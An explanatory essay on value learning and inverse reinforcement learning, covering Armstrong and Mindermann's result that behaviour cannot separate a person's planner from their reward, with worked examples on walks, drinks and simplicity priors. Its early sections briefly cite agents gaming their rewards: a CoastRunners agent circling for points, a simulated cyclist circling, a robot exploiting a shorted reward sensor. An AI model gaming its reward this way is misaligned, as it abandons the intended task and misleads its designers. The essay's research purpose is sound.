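# Small-error sensitivity and planner-reward unidentifiability in value learning

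## Inferring what people want from what they do

Value learning is the task of inferring what a person wants, usually as a reward function, from evidence such as their behaviour or feedback. Most interest in it comes from artificial intelligence, because hand-written goals often fail to capture what the programmers meant. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions the game CoastRunners, where a learning agent found a bug that gave it a high score for crashing round in circles, so it did not finish the course. Inferring the goal from what people do seems to avoid this problem.

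Two negative results limit what a learner can infer about people's wants from their behavior. First, a learner whose model of human decision-making is only slightly wrong can be badly wrong about what a person wants. Second, a learner that assumes nothing about how people decide cannot separate what they want from how they decide. Both results concern a simple formal setting, which a morning walk can illustrate.

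### The setting

A woman walks to work every day, either past a bakery or through a park. The standard formalism, a Markov decision process, describes her walk using states (home, bakery, park, office), actions (which way to go next), and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action. Here the transitions are certain, so if she heads for the bakery, she gets there. A reward function R assigns a number to every transition from a state s by an action a to a next state s', and these numbers represent what she wants. She dislikes the bakery queue, so the first leg of that route has a reward of −2, but she has a croissant on the second leg, which has a reward of 5. The first leg through the park has a reward of 1.5 and the second leg 0. Once she reaches the office, she stays there and receives no further reward.

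Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the bakery route is worth −2 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5 and the park route is worth 1.5. For a less patient walker with γ = 0.6, the bakery route is worth only 1, so the park route is better, even though the reward function is the same.

A policy is a rule that specifies which action she takes in each state, or the probability of each action. Its value is the discounted reward she can expect from following it, so a reward function and a discount rate together rank all her possible policies.

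Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function behind a given policy. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed this as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Theorists usually assume the learner knows the whole policy, so the difficulties below would remain even with unlimited data.

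Armstrong and Mindermann list the cases where a reward function is better to have than a copy of her policy: when the machine must outperform the human, when it must work in new environments, and when people need to be able to interpret it. How accurate the inferred reward must be depends on its purpose, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An engineer who uses IRL to aid imitation can accept a reward function that misdescribes the demonstrator, as long as the imitation improves. Value learning aims to find out what the woman actually cares about, so it needs a reward function that describes her correctly.

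### Why the learner needs a human model

Suppose she walks through the park every day. If she plans well, she prefers the park to the bakery. But she may wrongly believe the bakery opens at nine, or be following a habit from before it existed, and then she could take the same walks even if she loves croissants. The learner can't determine which explanation is right from her policy alone, so it has to assume something about how her wants turn into behaviour.

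A planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, linking what a person wants to what they do. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, the planner contains all of a person's rationality, irrationality and bias. The human model, which many papers call a behavioural model, is the planner that the learner *assumes* the person has.

Two human models dominate the literature. Both use a quantity Q\*(s, a), the discounted reward that she can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. At home, Q\* is 2.5 for heading to the bakery and 1.5 for heading to the park. Under the model of optimal choice she only ever takes actions with the highest Q\*, so she goes to the bakery every day. Under the Boltzmann-rational model she chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

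P(a in s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / (sum of exp(β Q\*(s, a')) over all actions a')

Here β is a positive number called the temperature parameter, though some of the papers call it an inverse temperature, as physicists would. When β is near zero, her choices are almost random, and as β grows, they approach optimal choice. Better actions are always more likely than worse ones, and every action has a nonzero probability.

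With two options, only the difference between their values matters, and the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference)). Her two routes differ in value by 1, so with β = 1 she takes the bakery route with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73% of the time. A learner with this human model inverts the formula. It takes the logarithm of the observed ratio, 73% to 27%, divides by β, and infers that the bakery route is worth 1 more to her than the park route. If the frequencies had been 88% and 12%, it would have inferred a difference of 2.

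A noisy chooser is therefore more informative than a perfect one, who goes to the bakery every day whether the gap is 1 or 100. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the same observation about people who compare two courses of behaviour. Noiseless comparisons show only the order of the options, while comparisons with Boltzmann noise also show how far apart they are. They add that this depends on the exact form of the noise and will fail for many other kinds. The learner's extra information therefore comes as much from the assumed form of the noise as from the woman's choices.

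A third common model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that a person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, and it gives choice probabilities of a similar exponential form. Nobody regards any of the three models as a full description of human beings. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. They expect every model of human behaviour to be somewhat wrong, except possibly in very narrow domains.

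### The ambiguity that remains with a correct model

Even with exactly the right planner, the learner cannot identify a single reward function, which is the ordinary problem of reward ambiguity.

Some of the ambiguity is a matter of units. Adding the same constant to every reward, including the rewards for sitting in the office afterwards, raises every policy's value by the same amount. Multiplying all the rewards by 3 triples every policy's value. Neither change affects how the policies rank, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days was warmer.

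Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that gives a number, the potential, to each state, and define a new reward function by

R₂(s, a, s') = R₁(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The reward for each transition now includes the discounted potential of the state it enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves. In the walk, with γ = 0.9, suppose the bakery has a potential of 4 and every other state has 0. The reward for the first leg of the bakery route changes from −2 to −2 + 0.9 × 4 = 1.6, and the reward for the second changes from 5 to 5 − 4 = 1. The route is worth 1.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.5, the same as before. Under the original reward function, she puts up with the queue for the sake of the croissant, while under the new one she enjoys queueing and is only mildly fond of croissants. No amount of watching her on this walk will show which reward function is hers.

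The reason is a cancellation that holds in general. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms sum to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket meets a −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second meets a −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and this goes on down the line. The leftover term at the far end shrinks to nothing because γ is below 1. All that survives is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where she starts and not on what she does. Every policy loses the same amount, so the ranking stays as it was. The cancellation does require the γ in the shaping formula to be the same γ that discounts her rewards. (A constant shift is the special case where Φ is the same in every state.)

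Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping preserves optimal policies, and that any other added reward may change them unless one knows more about the environment. They wanted to add rewards that guide a learning agent without corrupting its goal. Klassen (2016), in a set of slides on that paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example of an added reward that goes wrong because it doesn't cancel out. A bicycle loses 1 for every step and gains 100 at the goal, with no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gains 2 and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain reward for ever by going forward and back without reaching the goal. If the bonus comes instead from a potential that rises by 3 from one state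 to the next, the step back loses an extra 3, and going forward and back no longer gains reward. Klassen quotes a case from practice by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards its goal but did not punish it for driving away. The cyclist drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The last transformation, which Skalse and Abate call S'-redistribution, applies when an action's outcome is uncertain, say because the bakery is sometimes shut. It moves reward from one possible outcome to another while keeping the action's average reward the same. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies in an environment identically if and only if some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution turns one into the other.

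The amount of ambiguity that remains depends on the human model. If the woman is Boltzmann-rational and the learner knows β, her choice frequencies fix the scale, leaving only potential shaping and S'-redistribution undetermined. If β is unknown, the learner can infer only β times the difference, so the scale is undetermined too. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for this walk because all the reward functions left rank her policies the same way. More remains ambiguous if she always chooses optimally. If there were a third route along the ring road, a walker who always took the bakery route would never show whether she preferred the park or the ring road, so a learner would have to guess which to recommend when the bakery street was closed. Skalse and Abate showed that, except in the smallest environments, with one state and two actions, some reward functions always agree on every optimal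 policy but rank the other policies differently.

Skalse and colleagues propose that ambiguity does no damage if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the application at hand. It can still cause problems when someone uses the learned reward in a new environment, where reward functions that gave the same result in the old one may give different results. More evidence can resolve some of the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann, using a classification from Amin and Singh, note that constants and scaling are unproblematic, and that observing optimal behaviour across a sufficiently wide class of environments resolves the rest.

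Ordinary reward ambiguity arises when the learner knows the planner correctly. The two negative results instead concern cases where the learner's knowledge of the planner is wrong or missing.

### The two negative results

Small-error sensitivity concerns a learner that assumes one slightly misspecified human model. It might assume Boltzmann-rational choice with γ = 0.9, for example, when the woman's actual planner is close to that but different. In the notation of Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, her actual planner g maps her true reward function R\* to the policy g(R\*). The learner, whose human model is f, settles on some reward function R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R\*). R_H can be far from R\* even when f is close to g, for instance when they differ slightly in the discount rate. How often this happens matters because no human model will ever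 be perfect. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, write that reward learning "seems ill-fated" if small errors in the model can lead to catastrophic errors in the inference. They constructed cases where this occurs, and also found conditions under which the error in the reward stays in proportion to the error in the model. To study this question separately, they assumed the reward was identifiable, calling identifiability "orthogonal" to their subject.

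Planner-reward unidentifiability arises when a learner assumes no particular human model. Given the woman's exact policy, it looks for a compatible pair, meaning a planner and a reward function that together produce that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if the planner may be any function, every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. The woman may love croissants and plan well, or loathe them and plan so perversely that she ends up at the bakery every morning, and her walks fit both descriptions equally well. Under ordinary ambiguity, a learner with a known β could infer that the bakery route was better for her, though not whether she minded the queue. If the planner is unknown, the learner cannot infer even which route was better for her, and observing her in other towns or on other errands would not necessarily resolve this.

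## Any reward function can be made to fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the environment and the person's whole policy π, so watching the person further would teach it nothing. The learner has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R. A pair (p, R) is compatible if p(R) = π. They also assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that the person always takes the same action in a given state.

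Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever the reward function is. For the woman walking to work, this planner would be pure habit.

The converse half of the theorem is that if a planner can produce π at all, some reward function makes it do so. For the optimal planner, such a reward function always exists. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) constructs one by assigning a reward of 0 to every action the person takes and −1 to every action she avoids. A learner can therefore explain any behaviour by adjusting the reward function if it assumes perfect rationality, or by adjusting the planner if it assumes a particular reward function.

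Some compatible planner-reward pairs are more believable than those in which the planner ignores its input. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a hand of poker in which Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, though he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and believe that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win big, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, yet both versions of Alice act rationally given their estimate of Bob's cards.

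### Counting the planners

A small example shows how little the learner can infer from observed behaviour. Suppose a person chooses between tea and coffee every morning and evening. There are two states with two actions each, and each of the four state-action pairs has a reward of 0 or 1. This gives 2⁴ = 16 reward functions and 2² = 4 policies. A planner assigns one of the 4 policies to each of the 16 reward functions, so there are 4¹⁶ planners, about 4.3 billion.

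The person drinks coffee both times. A planner is compatible with a given reward function, such as the one that gives 1 to tea and 0 to coffee, if it turns that function into the coffee-coffee policy. It can turn each of the other 15 reward functions into any of the four policies, so 4¹⁵ planners, about 1.07 billion, are compatible. The count is the same for all 16 reward functions, including the one that gives 1 to coffee and 0 to tea.

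Suppose the learner considers all planners equally likely, whatever the person wants. By Bayes' rule, its belief in a reward function after the observation is proportional to its earlier belief multiplied by P(π | R), the probability of the observed policy given that reward function. This probability is 4¹⁵ / 4¹⁶ = 1/4 for every R, because the observation rules out three quarters of the planners paired with each reward function. The learner's beliefs about the reward therefore don't change.

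When the planner is known, the same observation can identify the reward function. If the person always takes the drink with the higher reward, and takes tea when the rewards are equal, then choosing coffee twice is consistent with only one of the 16 reward functions, the one that assigns 1 to coffee and 0 to tea on both occasions.

### What the ignorance can cost

A machine that has to act for someone whose reward function it cannot determine might try to play safe. Regret measures how well this works. The regret of a policy under a reward function R is the value of the best possible policy minus the value of the policy in question, both measured by R. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound on it from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied agents that receive a false reward signal, such as a household robot that gets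 the maximum reward for standing in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. For any policy π,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π' and R of Reg(π', R))

Whatever the machine does, then, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the largest regret possible in that environment.

Suppose a machine serves one drink, tea or coffee, and the rewards lie between −1 and 1. This is an environment with one state and two actions. If the machine always serves the same drink, say coffee, its worst-case regret is 2, the highest possible, which occurs when coffee is worth −1 to the person and tea is worth 1. If it tosses a fair coin, the same person gets 0 on average instead of 1, so the regret is 1. No other policy has a lower worst case. If the machine serves tea with probability q, its regret is 2(1 − q) for this tea drinker and 2q for a coffee drinker with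 the opposite rewards, and the larger of the two is never below 1. The theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved allows for random policies, so it covers the coin toss.

Everitt and colleagues prove the bound by pairing each possible world with its reverse. Their rewards run from 0 to 1, so the reverse of a reward function R is 1 − R. Any corruption of the signal in the original world has a counterpart in the reversed world that gives the machine the same observations. The machine therefore behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards over t steps in the two worlds add up to t. Its average regret across the two worlds is half of the largest regret possible there, so its regret in at least one of them must be that high or higher. The robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes, but it cannot rule out that the reward for cakes is the false one. The same reasoning applies when the evidence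 is a person's behaviour, because every policy is compatible with both R and its reverse.

This can happen even when the learner has partial information. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem for any sufficiently varied set of candidate reward functions. In its simplest example, the true reward function assigns value to one of two states, but the learner has no information about which. The best it can do is alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value whichever state is rewarded.

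These worst-case bounds don't show how likely the worst case is. A machine with good reason to think that most people like tea could serve tea and expect to do well, but it could not get that reason from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe the regret as "near-maximal", which is more than the theorem they borrow guarantees, although a machine that confidently maximised the reverse of the true reward function would have the maximum regret.

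### Why more environments need not help

Observing an agent in more environments does reduce ordinary reward ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set aside differences of unit, which no experiment can remove. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental unidentifiability. It arises because the agent never faced a choice that would have revealed which reward it has. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also care a little about a square y on the way. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, then y matters to it, and the distances give some idea of how much.

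A single maze leaves much of the reward function undetermined. In simulations on 10-by-10 grids, Amin and Singh gave one square a reward of 10, five squares a reward of 1 and the rest nothing. The best method that used a single maze still got the reward of at least one square wrong by more than 5.

If the experimenter can build any environment at all, a small number of them is enough. The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error allowed. The procedure has two stages:

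1. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the partner state. An agent that stays shows that it values this state at least as much as the other. Each round eliminates half of the candidates for the best state, and the same method finds the worst.
2. In every remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds by binary search until the agent is indifferent, which gives the value of that state on a scale from worst to best.

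(Because Amin and Singh attach rewards to states instead of transitions, potential shaping does not arise.)

Both stages assume that the agent chooses optimally in every environment. Suppose the experimenter runs the procedure on someone who always picks the worst option by her own reward function. She stays when she would be better off leaving, and she accepts gambles she should refuse. The binary search still converges, but on the reverse of her reward function. The experimenter could not detect the error from her choices, because an optimal agent with the reversed reward function would have made the same ones.

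The general reason is that a collection of environments can be treated as one larger environment, with each state labelled by the environment it belongs to. The person's behaviour across all of them is then a single policy, so Theorem 1 still applies. The learner has more behaviour to explain, but the planner is still unrestricted.

Armstrong and Mindermann claim only that more environments do not *necessarily* help. If the learner already knows that the planner belongs to a small family, such as optimal planners with different discount rates, new environments can distinguish between its members. In practice, people would also work out what Alice wants by watching her play other hands, particularly ones where she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this in a footnote, but add that anyone who reads Alice in this way has already made a great many normative assumptions about which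 wants are plausible and what counts as a mistake. For example, an observer has to assume that she wants the same thing from one hand to the next.

### The comparison with Hume

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of the is-ought problem. The philosopher David Hume argued that claims about what ought to be never follow from claims about what is without a further assumption. In their comparison, behaviour is the "is", the reward function is the "ought", and the further assumption is the one about the planner.

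The comparison is imperfect for the reward function, because what a woman wants seems to be a fact about her, separate from whether anyone ought to act on it. It works better for the planner. Calling her trip to the bakery a mistake means judging that, given what she wants, she should have gone another way. Even a complete record of her movements doesn't contain that judgement, so the learner has to supply it.

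In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a simple agent whose whole algorithm is known. The agent starts by pressing button B(0), and switches between B(0) and B(1) each time an outsider presses button X. This algorithm fits three different accounts of what the agent wants. It may want to press B(0), in which case X is something like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press B(1), in which case X frees it from an annoying obligation. Or X may change what the agent enjoys, so that it always does what it wants.

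Some readers of an earlier version, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, replied that such an agent has no wants to discover. One pointed out that a retractable pen also behaves differently after someone presses its button, and asked what the pen's values were. Armstrong answered that considerations of doubtful relevance also sway many human values, especially those that people haven't examined much. If he is right, there may be no correct way to divide some human behaviour into a planner and a reward function. Theorem 1 does not settle this, because it holds whether the true reward function is hidden or doesn't exist.

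### Whether the theorem is trivial

The authors call the proof trivial and the result unsurprising, since they assumed nothing about how people plan. Everitt and colleagues similarly remark of their own theorem that if the corruption can take any form, the observed reward has effectively no connection to the true one. A natural objection is that nobody takes all planners seriously. A commenter on Armstrong's post agreed that learning requires extra assumptions but replied that "we have plenty of natural assumptions to choose from". That morning the commenter had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves in the gut, which seemed reason enough to discard any reward function on which they had wanted the stabbing.

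The objection is sound as a defence of existing methods, since they all assume some human model. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result for this point, that methods which learn from behaviour alone inevitably rest on strong assumptions. But making a sandwich doesn't rule out that the commenter wanted to be stabbed and planned against their own goals, because such a person would also have made one. The commenter's reason to reject that explanation is a prior belief that people seldom want to be stabbed and seldom plan against their own goals. The belief is a very good one, but a learner needs to get it from a source other than the sandwich-making.

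The two drinks show how much depends on such beliefs. Suppose a learner gives a probability of 90% to the planner that takes the better drink, and spreads the other 10% evenly over all 4.3 billion planners. It starts with equal probabilities for the 16 reward functions, about 6% each. After it sees the two coffees, the probability of the reward function that favours coffee both times rises to 71%. Another learner starts the same way, but gives its 90% to the planner that takes the worse drink, with the same rule for ties. After the same two coffees, it gives 71% to the reward function that favours tea both times. Both learners had assigned the two coffees a probability of about 8%, so the observation gives no reason to trust one over the other. In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, P(π | R) is the sum over planners of P(π | R, p) P(p), which can't be calculated without choosing P(p).

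Excluding the bizarre planners is not always enough either. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) contains a similar result for a reasonable model of how people compare pairs of options. The log-odds of choosing option i over option j are β(vᵢ − vⱼ) + η, where vᵢ and vⱼ are the rewards of the options, β is the person's attention to them, and η is a default pull towards one option regardless of its merits. Suppose someone chooses i over j 80% of the time, which makes the log-odds 1.39. If β = 1 and there is no default, i is better for her by 1.39. But with the same β, j could be better for her by 2 if the default pull towards i is 3.39, perhaps because i is always at the top of the screen. For any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly. More comparisons of the same kind, a larger model or a Bayesian prior cannot by themselves recover the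 ranking that she would give after deliberation. If the learner can assume that the defaults are zero, it can recover the order of the options, because attention cannot be negative, but not the sizes of the gaps between their rewards.

How much this matters depends on what the learner is for. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews inverse reinforcement learning together with a parallel literature in economics on inferring preferences from sequences of choices. Choices alone don't fully reveal preferences, so both fields add assumptions, which differ because their goals differ. Some predictions about how people would behave in changed circumstances can be made without fully identifying their preferences. That is enough for someone who only wants those predictions, but not for a machine that is supposed to give people what they want.

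Armstrong replied to the commenter that nobody has yet spelled out the natural assumptions in enough detail to make IRL work. Ruling out a single reward function takes at most one bit of information, but there are enormously many of them, and narrowing them down to a reasonable one takes far more. The commenter still thought that a few simple constraints and a large data set might be enough, and the two did not agree. According to another reply in the same discussion, any such assumptions would inevitably be misspecified, which could cause other problems. For example, human actions might, through effects nobody yet understands, make a dystopian future more likely than random actions would. A learner that assumed people were better than random at getting what they want might then infer that they prefer the dystopia.

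Armstrong and Mindermann class their result with the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no method of learning or search does well on every possible problem. Researchers usually get around these theorems by favouring simpler hypotheses. Such a prior over planners would be convenient because it would need no knowledge of human beings, and Armstrong writes that he at first thought it might help here too.

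## Choosing the simplest explanation does not recover the true reward

Occam's razor is the rule to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. A learner needs a measure of simplicity to apply this rule to planners and reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A record of a million coffees in a row has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than list the results. A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a probability proportional to 2^(−K), so every extra bit halves the probability.

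Suppose a person has drunk coffee on ten mornings and a learner has to predict whether the eleventh drink will be coffee or tea. If all 2,048 sequences of eleven drinks are equally likely, only two match the ten coffees, one ending in coffee and one in tea, and the learner has no reason to favour either. This is a small example of a no-free-lunch theorem. A simplicity prior breaks the tie because "coffee every time" has a shorter program than "coffee ten times, then tea", which must also contain the number ten and the exception. If these take 8 extra bits, the odds on coffee are 256 to 1.

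According to *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, there is no consensus on whether the justification for favouring simplicity is metaphysical, epistemic or pragmatic. The question is not pressing in prediction, because a learner that favours the wrong hypothesis will eventually see evidence against it. But compatible pairs of planner and reward function all predict the same behaviour, so observing more behaviour will never change the odds the prior sets between them.

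### Three degenerate explanations

Suppose the bakery is shut on Mondays, but the woman who walks to work keeps forgetting this and goes there every day. A sensible compatible pair would combine a liking for croissants with a planner that works well except that it forgets the Monday closure. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other compatible pairs, which they call degenerate, and their construction works for any policy π.

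The simplest explanation to state combines the indifferent planner p_π, the purely habitual one from the proof of Theorem 1, with a reward function that is 0 everywhere, meaning that the woman wants nothing.

Another pair uses the greedy planner p_g, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward R_π gives 1 to the action that π takes in each state and 0 to every other action, so the greedy planner reproduces π. Under this pair, the woman is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, including walking to a locked door.

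The last pair is the negative of this one. The negative of a planner p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. The anti-greedy planner −p_g therefore takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward function −R_π assigns −1 to every action the woman takes and 0 to every other action. Under this pair, she hates everything she does and reliably chooses the worst action available. The pair still produces her actual behavior because the two minus signs cancel: −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

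A machine that inferred she wanted nothing would have no reason to do anything for her. One that maximised R_π would help her carry on as before and never remind her that it was Monday, while one that maximised −R_π would try to stop her doing anything she normally does. None of the three pairs singles out forgetting Mondays as a mistake, because she has no regret under the first two and loses the same amount at every step under the third.

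### Why the degenerate pairs are so simple

Suppose the shortest program for any pair compatible with the woman's policy is 10,000 bits long. A program for the indifferent planner with zero reward can start by running those 10,000 bits to get a planner and a reward function. It applies the planner to the reward function to obtain π, wraps π in a function that ignores its input, and pairs that function with a zero reward function. These extra steps take a few lines of code, however complicated the woman's policy is.

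The greedy pair takes little more code than π itself. Its reward function runs π on a state and returns 1 if the result matches a given action and 0 otherwise. Its planner loops over the actions and returns the one with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair adds two minus signs. These degenerate pairs contain little beyond the information needed to produce the policy, which every compatible pair must contain.

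Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if each of these three constructions, and the negation of any pair, adds at most c bits. It follows that in a c-reasonable language, the three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair compatible with the policy (Proposition 7).

Proposition 8 compares any planner-reward pair (p, R) with its negation (−p, −R). If (p, R) is compatible with π, so is (−p, −R), because (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. In a c-reasonable language, negating a pair adds at most c to its complexity. Negating it twice gives the original pair, so the two complexities differ by at most c.

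The negated pair is in some ways worse than the degenerate ones, because it preserves all the detail of the true explanation. In the negated version of the sensible account, the woman hates croissants and plans skilfully to get them. On Mondays she forgets that the bakery is shut, and so avoids a croissant by mistake. A learner could exclude every suspiciously trivial planner and still be left with this one. A machine that believed this explanation would work against her on everything she cared about.

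### The conjecture about the true pair

Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate pairs have close to minimal complexity, but it doesn't establish how complex the true pair is. If the true pair were the simplest, a learner with a simplicity prior could still find it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need their Conjecture 9, which they don't prove. It states that the complexity of a pair people would accept as reasonable is not close to the minimum. By "reasonable" they mean compatible with human judgements about rationality, and they remark that anyone who could formalise this would probably have solved the original problem.

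Part of Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence is how much detail a reasonable planner-reward pair must contain. They cite Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2004), who found that the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. This is an example of anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence people's estimates. A reasonable planner has to include the exact size of this effect and account for why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and for differences between individuals. A planner and a reward function together determine the person's regret in every state, so the true pair implies an enormous table of numbers about bias. People don't notice this complexity because judging others comes easily to them. Armstrong and Mindermann compare it to social skills, which also feel simple but are very hard to program.

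This argument is incomplete because the policy already contains much of the detail. If an irrelevant number makes someone pay more for chocolate, a full description of her behaviour includes that. But the policy does not include the judgement that paying more because of the number is a bias, while paying more because the chocolate tastes better is not. The conjecture holds only if this judgement takes many additional bits to specify.

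The evidence for this is that people's judgements vary. Miller (1984) compared how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour and found systematic differences. Slovic and Tversky (1974) studied the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which common answers conflict with a standard axiom of rational choice, and found that people disagreed about which answers were rational. When the experimenters argued for one side, some participants changed their minds. Schuman and Ludwig (1983) found that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. If judgements depend on such things, then anyone who picks one planner-reward pair as the reasonable one adds information about their own culture and personality, and even about how the question was put to them.

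Armstrong and Mindermann also point to the long failure to find a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour. The economist Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference (1948) is the most explicit attempt. It assumes that people choose rationally, but someone who fails to achieve a goal she could have achieved did not necessarily want to fail.

The failure is weak evidence. Physicists haven't found a complete set of laws either, and few people conclude from this that the true laws are not the simplest explanation of what physicists observe. The variation in judgements is better evidence, but it is unclear how many bits it amounts to. If a thousand different pairs were consistent with people's judgements, singling out one of them would take only about 10 bits, or none if it happened to be the shortest.

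Critics of the paper have raised the more basic possibility that the shortest program for producing a person's behaviour works by representing what she wants and how she decides. The true pair would then be the simplest, however complicated it was. The degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, because the shortest way to write their π would be as p(R), using the true p and R. The table of biases would not count against the true pair, since a short program could calculate it from p and R.

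Propositions 7 and 8 do not rule this out. But nobody has found a short program that extracts biases from behaviour, and the shortest program for a human being may not have one part for wants and another for planning. It might have twenty parts, and someone would then have to decide, on grounds other than program length, which of them a machine should serve and which it should correct.

People seem to use simplicity when they judge motives. Suppose a man gives to charity rarely, always in public, and to causes that help hardly anyone. He may care about the poor and have a separate reason for each of these habits, or he may want others to think that he cares. The second explanation is simpler, and most people would probably believe it. But they also assume that he is fairly good at getting what he wants. Without that assumption, it would be about as simple to say that he wants people to think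 him heartless and keeps failing.

### What counts as close

Complexity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their informal theorem is false in some languages. One could design a language in which the program for the true pair is the single symbol 0 and the programs for all other pairs are extremely long. Between any two languages, the complexity of every object differs by at most a fixed constant, the length of a program that translates between them, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. How to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. The definition of a c-reasonable language deals with rigged languages by requiring the constructions to be simple, with c as the bound, so the two propositions are informative only to the extent that c is small.

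How small c has to be depends on how the learner uses complexity. Twenty bits is only 0.2% of a 10,000-bit program, but a simplicity prior makes a pair about a million (2²⁰) times as likely as one that is 20 bits longer. In prediction, twenty observations that each favour the longer hypothesis by 2 to 1 would cancel this advantage. Observations of behaviour can't cancel it between compatible pairs, because those pairs all predict the same behaviour.

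Suppose c is 20, the true pair is the simplest, and the three degenerate pairs and the negated pair are each exactly 20 bits longer. If there were no other candidates, the learner would give the true pair a probability of 99.9996%. If the true pair were instead 40 bits longer than each of the degenerate pairs, its probability would be about one in three trillion. Both cases satisfy Propositions 7 and 8, so whether the degenerate pairs make Occam's razor fail depends on Conjecture 9, which is unproven.

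The negated pair does not depend on the conjecture, but the exact difference in length matters here too. Suppose a learner has narrowed the candidates down to (p, R) and (−p, −R), and gives the first a probability of q. The expected reward is qR + (1 − q)(−R) = (2q − 1)R. A machine that maximises expected reward will act exactly as if it were certain of R when q is above one half, and certain of −R when q is below one half. A one-bit difference in length is enough, since it makes q either two thirds or one third. Which pair is shorter could depend on something as arbitrary as whether the language has a shorter command for finding a list's maximum or its minimum. If the pairs are equally long, q is one half and every course of action has an expected reward of zero.

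A commenter on the post *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* notes that, even under a simplicity prior, a temperature scale could give hotter objects either larger or smaller numbers. The commenter concludes that a machine should serve a person's actual preferences and not the function R, whose precise values are irrelevant. The choice of direction is harmless for temperature because anyone can hold the thermometer near a fire and see which way it moves. A learner would need a similar check to fix the sign of R, such as one case in which it already knew, from a source other than behaviour, which outcome was better for the person.

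Physics has a similar ambiguity, which might suggest that the argument proves too much, but in physics the ambiguity has no practical importance. Physicists divide events into laws and initial conditions, and they could write down degenerate pairs, such as an empty initial state with a law that lists everything that will ever happen. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper by one of its authors, compares general relativity with an "anti" version that makes identical predictions. No data will ever change the relative probability of the two theories, but either can be used to make the predictions. A machine acting on preferences, however, has to choose between R and −R, which recommend opposite actions.

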